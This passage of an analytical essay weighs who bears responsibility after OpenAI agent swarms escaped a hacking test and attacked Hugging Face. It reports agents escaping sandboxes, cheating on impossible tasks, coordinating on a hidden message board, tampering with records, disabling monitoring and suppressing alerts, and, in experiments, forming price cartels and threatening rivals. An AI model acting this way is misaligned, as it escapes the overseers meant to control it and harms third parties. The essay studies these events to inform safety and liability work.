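The test fits the idea of tight coupling less well. The agents moved quickly, from a foothold in one process to administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. But OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time without losing much, and a benchmark ends when it is stopped, unlike a reactor, which keeps producing heat after shutdown. Agents that ran a payment system or a power network would be closer to what Perrow had in mind.

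Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that had very few such accidents, although many would be expected. These high-reliability organisations included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small oddities as warnings. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck could halt operations if they saw something wrong.

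This research suggests that people can stop an accident from becoming a disaster without predicting how it would begin. OpenAI's staff did not need to foresee the attack on Hugging Face to act on the unauthorised messages they saw in May and June.

However, the organisations in these studies had practised for years with equipment that changed slowly, while AI developers replace their models every few months. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, some caused by safety measures. In 1968, for instance, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland. It had been circling a radar base so that its crew could tell an attack on the base from a broken communications link. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

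### OpenAI's explanation and Ajeya Cotra's surprise

OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Three independent conditions that each hold one time in a hundred would coincide one time in a million, but these conditions were connected. An impossible task kept a persistent agent searching until it reached the server where the messages were. Impossible tasks and persistent agents were also common in this test. The agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it, which makes a rare coincidence an unlikely explanation.

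The explanation is more plausible for OpenAI's products. In an evaluation OpenAI created after the attack, models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. But OpenAI routinely removed its products' safeguards for tests like the one that led to the attack, so the conditions were ordinary for its researchers, even though customers would rarely encounter them. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for sidelining "very basic engineering practices" that she says would have prevented the incident.

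Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, provides better evidence of surprise. She admits that she fundamentally misunderstood what had happened when she began the investigation, even though OpenAI had already announced the attack. She had imagined that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent started several others. She thought that reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled references to the summaries that agents write for themselves. She also expected the agents to be seeking the answers to their tasks, and did not anticipate that they would sacrifice their own chances for the group or tamper with their records on such a scale.

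Cotra now thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating by AI models publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover starting inside an AI company. She wrote in August that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company.

Her surprise is good evidence that even a specialist outside OpenAI could not have predicted the details. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have predicted, because the company's own systems had held signs of the message board since May. And the group's size and sophistication surprised her more than the possibility that agents would cooperate to cheat.

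### Prepare for surprises, or do not run the system

If developers can't foresee every failure, one could conclude that people should judge them by how they prepare and respond. OpenAI's plans since the attack fit this view. It assumes that agents may compromise any single part of its research systems, so it is designing them with several independent layers of protection. It recommends that organisations have their own AI agents continually attack their systems to find gaps before anyone else does. It is also spending more on monitoring what agents write as they reason, and says it will pace the development of new capabilities when safeguards need to catch up.

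Others have reached similar conclusions from the behaviour of groups. Bariach and Law want the environments that agents share to be resilient to bad actors, because there will always be some. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that only gradually expose the outside world to possible harm.

This standard suits developers because it lets them keep running swarms, but it is not necessarily lenient. A developer that failed to predict an attack could still be at fault for leaving its agents on a shared server, ignoring early warnings, or taking a week to find out whose agents had attacked another company.

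The opposite conclusion is that nobody should run a system whose failures they cannot foresee. Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, reasons this way about superintelligence. In a November 2025 remark carried by lightnews.app, he described people building something smarter than all humans without knowing how to control it, and asked, "how exactly does that turn out well for humans?" The notes to the Modern CTO Podcast's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* present an outright ban as perhaps the safest path. In a July 2026 interview with the writer Robert Wright, Leahy called the problem "political not technical". After the attack, he told Fortune, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit".

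None of these remarks is a call to ban today's agent swarms, which are not smarter than all humans. Leahy's reasoning applies to them only if a group can be beyond its developer's control even when its members are not superintelligent. The events of July are some evidence that this can happen, though OpenAI regained control once it knew what was happening.

Perrow weighed the risk of unforeseen accidents alongside how much harm a technology could do and what society would lose without it. He wanted to abandon nuclear power, restrict some other technologies, and keep and improve others, such as chemical plants and air travel. For agent swarms, much depends on whether people notice a failure in time and can repair the damage. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, and OpenAI could rebuild its servers. If Cotra is right that future swarms may hide their tracks better, a developer's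 skill at responding will matter less, because the developer may not know that a failure has happened.

A developer can also drop a particular arrangement and still use agents. ExploitGym measures what a single agent can do, so OpenAI could have run the same test with a separate package server for each agent.

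## The view that these failures were foreseeable

OpenAI could have run its test more safely, and California argues that it had every reason to. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling reporters that he rejects "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

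People who take this view can accept that agents are unpredictable. They can argue that a developer who knows this should restrain its agents, just as the owner of a dog that bites without warning should keep it on a lead. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably", and he counts this against the company.

### California's allegations

Bonta makes his claims "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things that the state believes but does not know first-hand. No court has ruled on them yet. He alleges that:

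- OpenAI knew that its models could find new security flaws and often took "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish a task;
- it builds safeguards into its public products but deliberately leaves them out when it trains and tests models;
- it tested the models in an environment that they could break out of, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control;
- in the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources;
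- it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Much of this agrees with what OpenAI has published, including the missing filters, the agents' takeover of the package server and the decision in June to let the run continue. But "ignored or missed" covers two different faults. Staff who ignore an alert have made a judgement, perhaps a bad one, while those who miss it have too little monitoring or colleagues who don't pass things on. OpenAI's account contains some of both, since on-call staff saw the message board in June but the leaders of incident response still had not heard of it in early July.

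The number of incidents is harder to interpret. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, the company was less open than it claimed to be, but neither figure shows how many incidents it knew about before the attack. If OpenAI first found one in September while searching old records, nobody could have taken it as a warning in June.

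Some of Bonta's other examples come too late to help him show that the failures were foreseeable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure suggests that the danger continued after July, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI could have expected beforehand.

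A more telling allegation is that OpenAI broke its own rules. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A company that writes down a precaution has presumably thought about what might happen without it. If California can prove the allegation, it will not have to rely on other people's opinions about what OpenAI should have known.

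### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit seems to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a longer version of the statement, given in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company also says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

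OpenAI is right that it was not alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had also disclosed cases of models cheating on hacking tests by leaving the test environment. In July, AISI said that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). OpenAI's monitoring of its models may have been ordinary too. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

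However, a practice can be both common and careless. The reply could even help California if the labs knew before July that models broke out of tests, because OpenAI would then have been warned. If they learned it from the attack and the searches that followed, OpenAI's surprise is easier to excuse. Pusateri's statement does not settle when they learned it.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked in August for the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This shows that OpenAI now considers such monitoring reasonable for all developers. But it made the request a month after disclosing the attack, and people learn things from accidents that they could not have known before.

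### Warnings published before July 2026

Anderson bases his claim that "None of this was unanticipated" on two publications from 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Lewis Hammond and colleagues divided the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They warned that a group could acquire goals as well as abilities that none of its members has. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, by Christian Schroeder de Witt, covered deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Anderson says it warned of rogue swarms with misaligned objectives, agents that work together to manipulate people, and attackers who split a harmful job into innocent-looking parts. He thinks recent incidents have confirmed all three warnings.

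Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' report, so he has some interest in showing that it was right. Still, the report was public 17 months before the attack.

The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large panel of experts, warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It also said that agents carry greater risks than chatbots because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

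None of these publications described a hacking test that spread to another company's systems. The closest precedent was in OpenAI's own safety report for its o1 model, published in September 2024. It described a hacking exercise in which the target program had failed to start, so the model could not solve the task as intended. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, used it to start a new copy of the target and read the flag. OpenAI said that when the goal "proved impossible", the model gathered more resources and reached it in an unexpected way. The company recommended several layers of defence for the systems that run such tests.

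This was the same kind of test at the same company. The task was impossible, and the agent got around it through badly secured infrastructure. But only one agent was involved, it stayed on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI called the behaviour benign. A reader in 2024 could have concluded from this that agents will use whatever they can reach, but not that they would recruit one another.

### Foreseeable in kind, foreseeable in detail

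Almost any event can be called foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how broadly it is described. Everyone could foresee that AI agents might do some harm in 2026, but nobody could foresee that an agent would post Hugging Face credentials to a message board on the morning of 10 July. The two sides cannot settle the dispute if each may choose its own description.

One way to choose among descriptions of a failure is to ask whether the developer could have used the description to identify a precaution, as a traffic engineer puts in lights because of the risk of collisions. A developer who knows that "agents may misuse a server that they share" has a reason to give each agent its own, but "agents may do harm" is too general to suggest any particular precaution. For the purpose of assigning fault, a failure is foreseeable in kind if people could have expected it under a description that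 pointed to a workable precaution.

OpenAI had trained its models to communicate through an official tool. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training them to work as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board. So OpenAI had good reason to expect some communication between agents on a shared server, but much less reason to expect coordinators, recruiters or property rules. Separate servers would still have kept the agents from gathering there, whether to trade file names or to organise an attack.

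Agents cheating on impossible tasks was probably the easiest of the three failures to expect. OpenAI had its own case in 2024. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version this way.

The cheating took a much stranger form in July, since the agents could already produce the flags and were trying to fool a grader that did not exist. A developer could still have limited how long an agent searched without progress, or given it an approved way to report that a task seemed impossible. Anderson suspects that agents would rarely have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If he is right, these precautions might have prevented much of what followed.

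The models "were told to hack", as KQED put it, but nobody told them to break into another company. Even specialists found this startling. Axios quotes Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, calling the attack "unlike anything we've seen before". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told his staff to remember it as the first true AI safety incident.

But OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet, and one obvious reason to do so is to prevent a hacking agent from attacking something outside. This does not prove that OpenAI foresaw such an attack, because developers also keep agents offline to stop them from looking up answers. Agents in another OpenAI job had already used strangers' login tokens on Hugging Face in May, though it is unclear whether OpenAI knew this at the time.

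Whether the escape was foreseeable also depends on how it is described. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents got out through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. OpenAI could hardly have repaired that specific flaw, since nobody had reported it. But OpenAI was measuring how well its agents exploit flaws, and it had placed ordinary commercial software between them and the internet, so it could have foreseen that they might find some flaw in that software.

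OpenAI would have needed to supply the software from a machine with no internet connection. Separate servers would not have been enough, because an agent could have exploited the same flaw in its own copy. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly concludes from the attack that, because there is no complete list of what a model might try, organisations should control the boundary around it with something outside the model.

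In all three cases, OpenAI could have expected the kind of failure that occurred, though this is least certain for the attack on a third party. No one could have predicted the details, but taking precautions did not require knowing them. It is harder to say that OpenAI could have foreseen the combination, because someone who expects agents to talk to each other, cheat and sometimes escape may still treat these as separate, manageable problems.

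### Hindsight

All of this is easier to see after the event. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect on judgements of fault in a 1995 experiment about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. They asked some participants whether the city should take the precaution, and 24% said yes. They told others that the city had not taken it and a flood had followed, and 57% found the city negligent. On these figures, knowledge of the flood accounts for more than half of the findings of negligence.

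The bias also affects which warnings people remember. Researchers have predicted many AI failures, and those that did not happen rarely come up in a lawsuit. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers have warned since at least 2024 that agents might collude by hiding messages in innocent-looking text, but OpenAI's agents wrote to each other in language that investigators could read.

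There is no good tally of how many such warnings have come true. Hammond and colleagues listed three types of failure and seven risk factors, and July's events fit one type, collusion, far better than the other two, miscoordination and conflict. A list that long is fairly likely to include whatever goes wrong next. This weakens Anderson's argument, because a developer reading the list in 2025 could not have known which entry to prepare for first. The same objection does little to weaken the argument from the o1 case, which concerned the same type of test and came with a recommendation.

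Even after the attack, state attorneys general looking for signs that OpenAI should have foreseen it did not recognise that many agents had worked together. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI that it had been "on notice of the risks". Relying on press reports, they listed warning signs such as notes that an agent had apparently left "for future versions of itself", with instructions for escaping OpenAI's constraints. They wrote throughout about a single agent. OpenAI's researchers publicly described the hidden message board two days later.

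It is unclear whether a reasonable team would have acted on what OpenAI's staff saw. According to the reporting that the attorneys general cite, OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. If one alert in a hundred led to a serious break-in, and stopping a test to investigate took half a day, a team that stopped for every alert would lose 50 days of testing for each break-in it prevented. Some teams would reasonably look for a rule that interrupts less testing, such as stopping only for the worst alerts.

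The alert in late June, however, was serious by almost any standard. It led staff to agents that were running without their usual filters and had gotten into other parts of the network. A team did not need to have read any research on swarms to see that these agents were somewhere they were not supposed to be.

AISI offers a partial comparison. It reacted quickly to its own alert in July, but its staff already knew what had happened at OpenAI and had still started the test without revisiting the risk. This suggests that capable teams can overlook this kind of danger when planning a test, and that they find it much easier to act after someone else has had the accident.

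The June alert may have looked unusual or routine at the time, depending on how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received and how those turned out. Internal records could show this, but Bonta complains that OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

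## The view that responsibility must be divided or attach without fault

OpenAI holds the records that would show whether it was careless. On the third view, a victim's compensation should not depend on those records, because several parties should share the cost or one should pay without proof of fault.

In July 2026, Hugging Face sought redress without a verdict when Delangue asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences against cyberattacks. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took Delangue's remarks on CNN as a hint that his company is too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. A deal like this can help a victim years before anyone establishes who should have known what, but it depends on the goodwill of the company that caused the damage.

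### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard even in principle to say which of them is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. He thought people usually deal with it badly, by blaming either the person at the top or the whole group. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the result and did so willingly.

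In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson adds that whether we can identify who is responsible depends in large part on how we describe the harm. It may be impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but easier to name people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, no single employee of OpenAI caused the attack on Hugging Face, but someone advised in June that the test did not have to stop. Thompson also argues that executives cannot excuse themselves just because they did not foresee a subordinate's exact mistake, since a competent executive expects common patterns of fault and guards against them.

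In his view, blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. But blaming individuals has limits too, since the damage from a disaster can seem far out of proportion to their combined mistakes.

Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and change it where necessary. If they neglect this job, we know whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to name individuals and instead blaming a "failure of imagination", which gave nobody in particular anything to fix. At OpenAI, such an overseer might have been in charge of everything that agents in separate tests could share, and might have put together what different staff knew about the message board.

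### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias raises a different problem, which can arise with one machine and one owner. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If you burn down your house while using a candle normally, you are responsible because you knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An instruction manual transfers control to the user by describing how the machine will behave.

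This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

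A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it is in use. But OpenAI's agents adopted plans and methods from their message board that no one at the company had given them, so Matthias's argument applies to them reasonably well.

Matthias's conclusion is too broad because he mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together. It may be unfair to blame the lift's manufacturer but still fair to make it pay for the missed meeting. He notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Someone who cannot control what a machine does may still be able to decide whether to switch it on, and Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

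In a 2015 reply that builds on that choice, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A company could likewise require an executive to sign for each swarm before it starts. The executive would be free to refuse, so the arrangement need not create a scapegoat, and a refusal would be a useful warning. The signature would mean little if the executive lacked the power to stop the swarm or could not find out what it was doing.

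Others worry that talk of a gap gives companies an excuse. A column on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that people deflect responsibility when they describe a system's ability to run unaided as if it were moral agency. Matthias may have some sympathy with this. Almost twenty years after his paper, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

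Joan Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that the responsibility gap is really the problem of many hands, unless we accept that a group can itself be responsible. If it is the problem of many hands, the right response is to look harder for the people involved. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The July attack looks more like fragmentation, since some people at OpenAI connected the sandboxes to a common server, others trained the models to persist, and others let the test continue.

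### Duties for developers, deployers and everyone else

If responsibility is going to be fragmented anyway, it helps to agree on the fragments beforehand. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes with a companion report on managing agents. One of its ten principles is multi-agent stability, meaning that a system can withstand failures that arise between agents. It divides the work as follows:

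- Developers set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context. They also work out how errors could spread, build up, feed back on themselves or strike many agents at once through common components.
- Deployers configure their systems within the developers' limits. They test how the agents behave together, even if each agent has already passed its own tests.
- Developers and deployers jointly design safeguards for the system as a whole, and test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

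This division makes sense because a developer knows how its agents work, while a deployer knows which other agents they will interact with. For example, a bank that rents a model can't retrain it, and the model's developer can't see the bank's files. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July, so it had all of these duties.

The joint duties are the weakest part. They recreate the problem of many hands, because each company can wait for another to organise the testing. Companies may also refuse to expose their agents to competitors. The companion report describes multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles in the field, and the report is not binding.

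Reid and colleagues divide the work by setting instead. An organisation that governs all the agents can apply every safeguard itself, while in a shared marketplace part of the work falls to whoever enforces the common rules. On the open internet, an organisation can limit its own agents' speed, spending and contacts, but most other safeguards require many organisations to cooperate.

That leaves some risks with no one in a position to deal with them:

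- No organisation can issue identities to all agents on the open internet, or withdraw them from agents that misbehave.
- No operator can stop a failure that is spreading across several platforms. A malicious update to a popular tool could affect agents at dozens of organisations within hours, and an operator that tried to halt everything might not have the legal protection to do so.
- Organisations discover incidents internally and rarely tell others, so the same failure can happen again elsewhere.
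- Some harms have no decisive contributor, so the victim has nobody to pursue.

As a model for agent identities, Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates for websites and that almost the whole web came to use. They suggest that a standards body with government funding could do something similar for agents, but none has taken this on. Defining the duties of developers and deployers more clearly would not solve this problem, because neither has the authority to act for everyone.

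### Responsibility without fault

The moral case for no-fault responsibility is that a company that profits from a risky activity should not leave strangers to bear the losses. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test and could not have opted out of it.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued on economic grounds in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For agent swarms, that will often be the developer or the deployer, which can isolate the agents, watch them and switch them off. Making a company pay for unforeseen failures also gives it a reason to look for them. If it pays only for failures it should have foreseen, it may avoid looking.

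In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell added that companies must decide how much of an activity to do as well as how carefully to do it. Suppose a test is worth $2 million to a developer. Even with every reasonable precaution, it has a 1% chance of causing $300 million of damage to others, an expected loss of $3 million. A developer that pays only when it is at fault will take the precautions and run the test. One that must pay for any damage it causes will cancel the test, which is better because the test does more harm than good on average.

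No-fault responsibility can also deter too much. Suppose that, in the same example, the test would also reveal security flaws whose repair is worth $5 million to other companies. The test is now worth $7 million in total and should go ahead, but the developer still compares its own $2 million with an expected bill of $3 million, and cancels. This matters particularly for hacking tests, which are partly meant to find dangers before the public encounters them. A subsidy for useful tests could correct the problem, but somebody would have to decide which tests deserve it.

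A small company may have the opposite problem. If the developer owns only $50 million, it cannot pay $300 million, so its expected bill is at most $500,000 and it runs even the harmful version of the test. Governments could require insurance, but insurers need their customers' losses to be mostly independent, and a thousand companies that use the same model could all suffer the same failure in the same week. For losses that large, a government may have to limit what each company owes and cover the rest from a public fund, which would weaken the incentive to be careful.

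No-fault responsibility could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. If a company pays for every harm it discovers, it saves money by not searching its records. A fault rule creates some of the same temptation, because a disclosure can contain evidence of carelessness. But under a no-fault rule, admitting that its agents were involved may be enough to make the company pay. Higher penalties for concealed incidents would help, but only if investigators have another way to find them.

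*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives: immunity for companies that adopt safeguards such as outside audits and disclosure, and a compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. Immunity would encourage openness but might leave the victim with nothing. A compensation scheme suits swarms especially well because a fund can pay even when nobody knows whose agent did the damage. However, if every company contributes the same amount to the fund, careful companies subsidise reckless ones.

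### Dividing a loss of $9 million

Often there is no single company to hold responsible. Srinivasan (2026) points out that an agent can choose other companies' agents while it works, so no human picks the combination. Suppose a farmers' cooperative sells its grain through an agent from company A. Company B's forecasting agent gives this agent a price "per ton", meaning the American ton of 907 kilograms. A's agent passes the number without the unit to company C's trading agent, which assumes metric tonnes of 1,000 kilograms and offers the whole harvest at that price. Buyers take it within minutes. The price is 9.3% too low, so the cooperative loses about $9 million on a harvest worth $97 million.

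An arbitrator dividing the loss by fault might assign 50% to A for dropping the unit, 10% to B for an ambiguous label and 40% to C for guessing.

The loss can be divided by each company's ability to prevent it. Suppose each company could have afforded one precaution. A would have had a 60% chance of preventing the loss by requiring a unit with every price, B a 30% chance by writing its units out in full, and C a 90% chance by comparing the price with the market before selling. Each company pays in proportion to its chance, so A pays 60/180 of the loss, B 30/180 and C 90/180.

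| Way of dividing the loss | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| By fault | $4.5 million | $0.9 million | $3.6 million |
| By ability to prevent | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |

Equal division needs the least investigation, but it rewards long chains of agents. If A's agent had brought in two more companies, A would owe only $1.8 million, even though every handover adds a chance for misunderstanding.

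Dividing responsibility by fault probably matches most people's sense of fairness, but if the arbitrator decides that all three companies took reasonable care, the cooperative bears the whole $9 million.

Dividing responsibility by ability to prevent the error puts the most pressure on C, which was best placed to catch it, and works even if nobody was careless. But the percentages describe what would have happened with precautions that nobody took, so the companies' lawyers would have many grounds to dispute them. The arbitrator would also have to count precautions that a company could have developed but didn't, because otherwise companies would have a reason not to develop any.

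All three methods assume that the companies can pay. If C has only $1 million, the cooperative recovers $5.5 million under division by ability to prevent. A and B could cover the missing $3.5 million in proportion to their own shares, raising their payments to about $5.3 million and $2.7 million. The cooperative would then get all its money back, but B would pay almost 30% of the loss even though it bore 10% of the fault.

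### Agents with no identifiable owner

None of this helps if nobody knows whose agent it was. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes how an agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. The person behind the agent later got in touch, but only anonymously.

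An agent could also outlast any connection to its owner. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, P.A. Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that moves money into a digital wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez accepts that no one has documented such an agent but argues that nothing in today's technology rules it out. California could sue OpenAI because the agents belonged to the company, but nobody would know whom to sue over Lucy.

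Property law can give abandoned things a new owner. But Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, warns that agents that can copy and govern themselves complicate those rules. People also claim abandoned property because they want it, and few would want an agent if owning it made them liable for damages.

Lopez proposes to make the agent itself liable. According to RNWY, a project the AI Rights Institute is building, an agent would first need a verifiable identity, with a record of what it can do and what it owns. It could then build a reputation, which would allow it to get insurance. *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* compares an agent's need for computing power to a person's need for food. Companies that supplied computing power to malicious agents could be liable for the damage, so an agent with a bad record would struggle to keep running. The institute does not want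 to rely on those suppliers alone, because it thinks that would drive rogue agents underground without giving them a reason to behave.

The proposal draws on Salib and Goldstein (2026), who argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and go to court. Without such rights, they think, humans and AIs could each find it safest to disable the other, even if that meant heavy losses. An agent with property would also have something to lose.

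But a reputation is useful only if it stays attached to the agent that earned it. The newsletter AI Frontiers notes that agents can split into versions, make identical copies or merge. If Lucy makes a thousand copies and one of them commits fraud, it is unclear whether the other 999 should lose their good reputations. One agent can also register many identities and have them recommend one another. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both prevents this and makes agents report bad experiences as readily as good ones.

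Deterrence also works only if the agent cares about staying in business. Lucy might, but an agent trying to finish a single task might not, and many of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. An agent that can get computing power with stolen credentials doesn't need to register. And if the agent owes the money rather than the person who deployed it, that person could give it $100, send it to do something dangerous and disown it.

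Keeping the person who launched an agent liable for it and all its copies would remove that loophole. If nobody can find that person, the victims could be paid from a fund financed by a levy on companies that rent out computing power. Those companies would presumably pass the cost on to customers who had nothing to do with the harm, much as taxes and insurance spread the cost of the blameless accidents that Matthias described.

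## How groups of agents behave in experiments

If a swarm fails only in ways its members would fail alone, a developer can learn most of what it needs to know by testing one agent. In 2026, several teams checked this by giving the same task to a single agent and to a group running on the same model. Most used Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and the more capable Mythos), and Anthropic employed or funded many of the researchers, so we know less about other companies' agents.

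### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often do the same thing when they face the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch (a separate line of work on the shared code), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

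Unlike a shared title, a shared plan for using something scarce can do harm. Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking often makes sense for one agent trying to get its job in, but it clogs the system when every agent does it.

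Good advice can also make a group of agents do worse. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 drivers choosing between two roads, with an agent based on a GPT model as each driver. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, presumably because each expected the rest to follow the tip. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not all end up on one road.

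These examples don't show whether the problem comes from the agents' individual choices or from how those choices combine. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates the two. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, and the researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. In half of the comparison, all nine members of a group saw the same number. In the other half, the researchers distributed the same prompts so that each member of a group saw a different number.

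With OpenAI's Sol model, groups whose agents shared a number completed 5.12 jobs on average, while groups whose agents had different numbers completed 7.25. Looking at the agents one at a time would have shown almost no difference, because they picked the option labelled A in 160 of 216 requests when they shared a number and in 158 of 216 when they had different numbers. Different numbers helped Google's Gemini about as much, but they did not help Haiku, which chose A every time.

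Similar agents can also stop competing. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they read the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

Economists have long known that sellers who meet repeatedly and see each other's prices may avoid undercutting one another, so a developer could have expected agents to do the same. The tendency also depends on training. Anderson reports that Claude began forming illegal cartels and threatening rivals in a simulated vending business after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared from a later model when Anthropic dropped the training it thought was responsible.

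### A search for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents a computer each, a shared forum and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents checked one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned piece of code, found 21.

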